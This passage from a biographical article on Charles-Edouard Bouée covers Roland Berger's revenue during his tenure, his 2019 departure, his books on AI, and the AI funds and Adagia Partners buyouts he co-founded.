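Roland Berger does not publish full accounts, and Lünendonk & Hossenfelder did not print an exact revenue figure for 2016 because it lacked the data. E3 Magazine (2021), Consulting Point and Lünendonk & Hossenfelder (2023) all give results from the same annual rankings for the years after Bouée left. The most recent results are in Lünendonk & Hossenfelder's *Lünendonk Ranking 2026* (2026).

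| Year | Worldwide revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | €616 million | City A.M. |
| 2015 | over €500 million | Lünendonk & Hossenfelder |
| 2016 | over €500 million | Lünendonk & Hossenfelder |
| 2017 | €550 million (estimate) | Lünendonk & Hossenfelder |
| 2018 | about €600 million (forecast in December) | Roland Berger |
| 2019 | about €642 million (calculated from the 8.1 percent fall in 2020) | E3 Magazine |
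| 2020 | €590 million | E3 Magazine |
| 2021 | €745 million | Consulting Point |
| 2022 | €870 million | Lünendonk & Hossenfelder |
| 2025 | €1,013 million | Lünendonk & Hossenfelder |

Revenue almost certainly did not double under Bouée. If €600 million were twice the starting figure, the firm would have earned only €300 million in 2014. That is about €110,000 for each of its 2,700 employees, less than half of what it earned per employee in 2018. Revenue would also have had to grow by two thirds within a year to pass €500 million in 2015. It first exceeded €1 billion in 2023, four years after he left.

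The claim about profit is impossible to check, but it could be true. Consultancy.eu credits Bouée with returning the firm to profitability, which suggests that it was earning little or nothing when he started, and a very small profit is much easier to quadruple than a large one.

Even the record is doubtful if it refers to revenue, since the forecast for 2018 was lower than the €616 million the firm reported for 2009. The final result may have been higher than the forecast, or the record may have been for profit. Marcus Berret, then chairman of the supervisory board, later called 2018 the firm's best financial year ever but didn't say how he measured it.

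Roland Berger recovered along with its industry. Lünendonk & Hossenfelder found that leading German consultancies grew by about 12.5 percent in 2017 and expected a similar rate in 2018. Roland Berger's sales rose by around 10 percent in 2017, according to Consultancy.eu, and the firm forecast 13 percent growth for 2018. It was therefore growing about as fast as its German competitors in a very good market. This was an improvement for a firm that had nearly sold itself five years earlier, but it fell far short of the plan to triple in size.

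### Re-election and departure

The partners re-elected Bouée for a second four-year term on 22 June 2018 in Munich, and Schaible remained his deputy. Berret said Bouée had put the firm on "a highly sustainable growth track". The partners could see profit figures that outsiders lack, so their vote is better evidence of his success than the press releases.

Less than a year later, on 7 June 2019, Bouée told the partners at their meeting in Berlin that he was stepping down that day. Roland Berger (2019) said that he had made the decision "in alignment with the Supervisory Board" and wanted to pursue new opportunities in innovation and artificial intelligence. Bouée said he was ready to put his experience "into entrepreneurial practice". Berret thanked him for arranging a smooth transition, and Bouée stayed on as an adviser.

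Consultancy.eu wrote that the timing of his departure had surprised the firm and was unusual for the head of a strategy consultancy. It suggested as a further reason that his work was largely complete, since he had restored growth and secured the firm's independence. *René Seyger elected to expanded Roland Berger supervisory board* (2020) also calls the departure surprising. If the supervisory board had agreed to the decision, it must have known beforehand, so the other partners and staff were presumably the ones surprised.

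The German business monthly manager magazin called Bouée's departure forced in a July 2019 headline. Neither he nor the firm said so, and a headline is not evidence of who might have wanted him to leave or why. The friendly public statements do not settle the matter either, since companies usually part politely with their leaders. His own explanation at least fits his later move into investing and artificial intelligence.

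Five men took over the management: Schaible, Collot d'Escury, Sascha Haghani, Satoshi Nagashima and Olivier de Panafieu. Schaible temporarily carried out the chief executive's duties. Bouée had given up the post in June 2019, though some accounts end his term in September, when the German trade press reported that Schaible was the new head of the firm. In April 2020 the partners held their first fully virtual meeting and elected Schaible as global managing partner, with Berret and Denis Depoux, the head of the China business, alongside him on the board of managing directors.

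## From consulting to AI ventures and Adagia Partners

When Bouée left Roland Berger in 2019, he said he wanted to work on innovation and artificial intelligence (AI), a subject he had been writing about for five years. Besides B & Capital, which he co-founded while running Roland Berger, he has co-founded three investment businesses. Alpha Intelligence Capital backs young AI companies, and Artificial Intelligence Quartermaster combines AI investment with advice. Adagia Partners, the best documented of the three, buys medium-sized companies in fields such as dental prostheses and aircraft interiors, and AI is only one of the tools it uses to improve them.

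### Books and statements on AI

Bouée published three books in French on machines and technology companies with the Paris publisher Grasset, according to IPEM's *Charles-Edouard Boue*, a biography for a 2026 private equity conference. The first, *Confucius et les automates* ("Confucius and the automatons"), came out in 2014, the year he became chief executive. Its title refers to both machines and China, which was the subject of his first management book.

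The second is a novel, *La Chute de l'empire humain* (2017), which Bloomsbury published in English as *The Fall of the Human Empire* in 2019. In it, a robot looks back on the rise of AI. The main claim, reflected in the title, is that human dominance is an empire and can fall as other empires have, this time to machines that people built. The robot narrator makes the idea vivid but settles the outcome in advance, so the novel can illustrate the claim but not prove it.

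In May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, Bouée told the French business daily La Tribune that AI was going to be "an enormous tsunami". He also had a commercial reason to say this, since Roland Berger was selling digital projects at the time and clients who expect major disruption are more likely to hire advisers.

He joined the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council in June 2019, the month he resigned from Roland Berger, and co-chaired its project on "Positive AI Economic Futures".

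*L'ère des nouveaux Titans* ("The age of the new Titans", 2020), whose subtitle translates as "weightless capitalism", deals with companies such as Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. In the French press that autumn, Bouée argued that the financial system creates such giants and that they had in turn produced "geopolitical titans". He also said that the technology companies had been absent during that year's crisis.

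### Alpha Intelligence Capital

Alpha Intelligence Capital is a venture capital fund that buys stakes in companies whose products depend on advanced AI research. Most young companies return little or nothing to their investors, so a fund like this needs a few very large successes to cover its losses on the rest.

Bouée's co-founder, Antoine Blondeau, has much more experience building technology companies. He ran Dejima, whose software powered a US military research project that later evolved into Apple's assistant Siri, according to Adagia Partners' *Antoine Blondeau*. He has also invested in SpaceX, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and the games company Epic Games. This list combines personal and institutional investments, so it is not a list of the fund's holdings.

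According to Fundable's investment database entry *Alpha Intelligence Capital*, the fund is based in Luxembourg, gets its money from entrepreneurs and has made 34 investments. In 13 of them it was the lead investor, which usually negotiates the terms for the group. These figures do not show whether the fund has made money, and it does not seem to publish its returns.

The database dates the fund to 2018, when Bouée was still running Roland Berger, but according to his own biographies he has invested through it since 2019. Both could be right, because a new fund often spends months raising money before it invests.

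Bouée's role in the fund appears to have shrunk. The newspaper Les Echos once described him as its co-founder and co-manager. Alpha Intelligence Capital's staff page, *Team power*, lists Blondeau as managing partner and Bouée only as an adviser. The advisers help assess possible investments and support the companies the fund has invested in. Others include the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Siri's co-founder Adam Cheyer and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

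### Artificial Intelligence Quartermaster

Bouée and Blondeau also founded Artificial Intelligence Quartermaster, or AIQ. IPEM calls it "a global platform for AI investment, advisory and innovation", which could describe a fund, a consultancy or a business that develops new products. The biography lists no investors, clients or deals, so AIQ's existence is weak evidence of Bouée's record as an AI investor.

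### What Adagia Partners buys

Bouée founded Adagia Partners in 2020 with Sylvain Berger-Duquene and Nicolas Holzman, and the French financial press announced the firm in February 2021. Bouée had advised companies and run a consultancy but had never led a buyout fund, while his co-founders had buyout experience. Berger-Duquene had worked at the investment firms Astorg and Montagu, and Holzman had been a partner at PAI, according to the private investment news service Preqin News. Like Roland Berger, Adagia is owned by its partners.

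Adagia Partners looks for companies worth between €150 million and €600 million in France, Germany, Switzerland and the Benelux countries. It buys in healthcare, business services and "tech industries". It lists three ways to make them more valuable: buying smaller companies to add to them, expanding abroad, and introducing new technology.

Adagia describes its fund as a leveraged buyout fund, meaning it buys companies partly with borrowed money. Suppose such a fund buys a company for €300 million, half of it borrowed, and later sells it for €450 million. After repaying the €150 million loan, the fund has €300 million, twice what it put in (ignoring interest and fees). Borrowing thus turns a 50% rise in the company's value into a 100% gain for investors, and it magnifies losses in the same way.

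Adagia had bought six companies by September 2026. The dates and sellers in the table come mostly from Adagia's own announcements, including Adagia Partners (2025) on AGN and Adagia Partners (2026) on PatrimOne. The details for Adhetec come from the law firm Paul Hastings (2023), and AGN's completion date comes from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. Teaserclub's *Adagia Partners*, a database entry and a less reliable source, covers Technoflex.

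| Company | Business | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Schwind | Lasers for eye surgery | Announced December 2021, from Ardian |
| Minlay | Dental prostheses | 2022 |
| Adhetec | Adhesive products for aircraft | April 2023, 75 percent, from Alvest |
| Technoflex | Flexible bags for medicines | 2024 |
| AGN | Planning of schools, hospitals and other public buildings | Completed October 2025, from Armira |
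| PatrimOne | Insurance broking for wealthy clients | Announced September 2026, from Weinberg Capital Partners |

None of these is an AI company in the sense that Alpha Intelligence Capital uses the term. Adagia usually buys one fairly large company in a fragmented industry and then adds smaller ones. Adhetec and Perrone, for example, now belong to a group called Insperial. The group has since bought MGR Foamtex, a British maker of soft furnishings for aircraft cabins, as the investment bank Lincoln International reports in *Insperial, a portfolio company of Adagia Partners, has acquired MGR Foamtex*.

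### Schwind, the first purchase

Schwind, a family business from Kleinostheim, near Frankfurt, dates from 1958. Surgeons use its lasers to correct poor eyesight by reshaping the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Its older product line, Amaris, uses an excimer laser, which removes thin layers of tissue. The newer Atos uses a femtosecond laser, which cuts inside the cornea with extremely short pulses of light. More than 1,300 Schwind lasers were in use in over 100 countries at the time of the sale.

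The seller, the French investment house Ardian, had invested in Schwind in 2016, according to Weil, the law firm that advised the chief executive, Rolf Schwind. Adagia bought Ardian's majority stake, and the family and the managers invested alongside it. The deal closed in February 2022, according to Adagia Partners' *Schwind eye-tech solutions*. The price has not been made public. Bouée sits on Schwind's board, according to Adagia's website.

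The plan was to keep Amaris growing and speed up worldwide sales of Atos. In its announcement, Adagia Partners (2021) also saw "significant opportunities in Tech-digital" and growing markets in Asia, but did not mention AI. It described one digital product, a network linking diagnostic instruments to the lasers, which Schwind already offered.

Rolf Schwind and his team stayed on at first. In October 2022 the company announced a generational change in its leadership, and Domenic von Planta, its former chief operating officer, later became chief executive. In 2023, under Adagia's ownership, the company had revenue of $83.7 million and earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) of $29.6 million, a high margin of about 35 percent, according to figures in Preqin's *Schwind Eye-tech-solutions GmbH*.

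A slowdown in Germany and delays in getting accreditation in China have since held Schwind back, and von Planta resigned in the summer of 2026, according to Benhaddou (2026) in *Adagia Partners en passe de boucler le premier closing de son deuxième fonds*, published by the French business news site l'Informé. Asia was part of the original case for the purchase. China is the market Bouée knows best, but even a well-connected board member may be unable to speed up accreditation there.

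### The size of the fund

Adagia set out to raise €750 million for its first fund and closed it in September 2023 with €1.1 billion. Nearly forty institutions invested, among them insurers, banks, pension funds and sovereign funds from Europe, the Middle East and the United States, along with wealthy families and individuals. The firm had spent close to €600 million by then, according to Adagia Partners (2023). Berger-Duquene told Preqin News that a new firm had to buy companies before it finished raising money, because it needed to show investors a track record.

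Later figures for the firm's size are higher.

| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €1.1 billion | Money raised by the final closing in September 2023 | Adagia Partners |
| €1.2 billion | The same first programme, as reported in 2026 | Benhaddou |
| €1.3 billion | "Investment platform", September 2025 | Adagia Partners |
| About €1.4 billion | Assets under management, June 2026 | Adagia's ESG report |

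The last figure comes from Adagia Partners' *Rapport ESG 2025* (2026), a report on environmental and social matters that French law requires. That figure includes co-investment funds, through which investors put extra money into particular deals, and this probably explains part of the difference. Bouée's conference biographies for 2025 and 2026 still put assets under management at €1.1 billion, but that is the sum raised in 2023, so €1.4 billion is the better figure for 2026.

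### Results so far

Adagia had not agreed to sell any of its companies by mid-September 2026, according to Benhaddou. Its investors do not yet know what they have earned, because a private company's value is only an estimate until someone buys it. The lack of sales is not in itself a sign of failure, since buyout funds often hold a company for about five years and Adagia has owned Schwind, its oldest holding, for less than that.

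Minlay looks the most promising. Adagia took control of it in 2022 at a valuation of about €350 million, and its annual revenue has since tripled to nearly €260 million. The market expects a sale in the second half of 2027. But Adagia's companies have together made more than fifty acquisitions, and Benhaddou does not say how much of Minlay's growth came from them. Acquisitions have to be paid for, and they can triple a company's revenue even if the combined businesses sell no more prostheses than they did separately.

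The same caution applies to Berger-Duquene's 2023 statement that the portfolio's EBITDA was growing by 25 to 30 percent a year. His firm had just finished raising money, and he did not separate growth within the companies from growth through acquisitions.

Adagia has almost fully invested its first fund and is raising a second, with a target of €850 million plus co-investments. In September 2026 it expected to reach half of that target within weeks. It plans about ten buyouts, averaging roughly €85 million each before co-investments. The first programme put nearly €1.2 billion into six companies and their acquisitions, about €200 million per company. The second fund therefore seems likely to make smaller investments, unless co-investors supply much of the money.

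### AI and Yann LeCun's role at Adagia

Bouée's biographies give AI more prominence than Adagia's own documents do. His entries for the RAISE Summit in 2025 and for IPEM in 2026 both describe the firm as rolling out new technologies, "and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in particular", with the existing managers of its companies. Neither entry makes a new forecast comparable to the 2017 prediction of a tsunami. In its announcement about AGN, Adagia referred only to "technology". Adagia Partners' *Report on the Exercise of Voting Rights* (2025) lists "Tech operational transformation" as one aim, alongside growth, acquisitions and environmental and social improvements.

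There is some evidence that Adagia's general language about AI reflects actual work. The firm hired a "Tech & AI Analyst", a former data scientist who had developed image-recognition software at the aerospace company Safran, according to Adagia Partners' *Mathieu Ract*. One specialist could help six companies choose and introduce AI tools, but could hardly build such systems for all of them. Adagia has published no figures for what AI has added to the companies' profits.

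LeCun is the best-known AI expert connected with Adagia. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was chief AI scientist at Meta for years. Adagia lists him as a senior adviser on "Digital & Tech", the same title it gives Blondeau. LeCun, Blondeau and Bouée all appear at both Adagia and Alpha Intelligence Capital. Adagia does not say how much time LeCun gives the firm or which companies he has helped, and an advisory title alone does not mean that he chooses its investments.

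### Bouée's present position

Benhaddou reported in September 2026 that Bouée had given up all operational duties at Adagia. He remains a shareholder and chairs the supervisory board, while Berger-Duquene and Holzman lead the firm. Adagia's website still listed him as a managing partner in early December. Benhaddou's account is probably more accurate, because it describes a specific change and firms are often slow to update their staff pages.

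His new post is hard to reconcile with Adagia's ESG report of June 2026, which describes the supervisory board as made up of six independent members. A co-founder who still owns shares would not normally count as independent. The report mainly covers 2025, so he may have joined the board after that.
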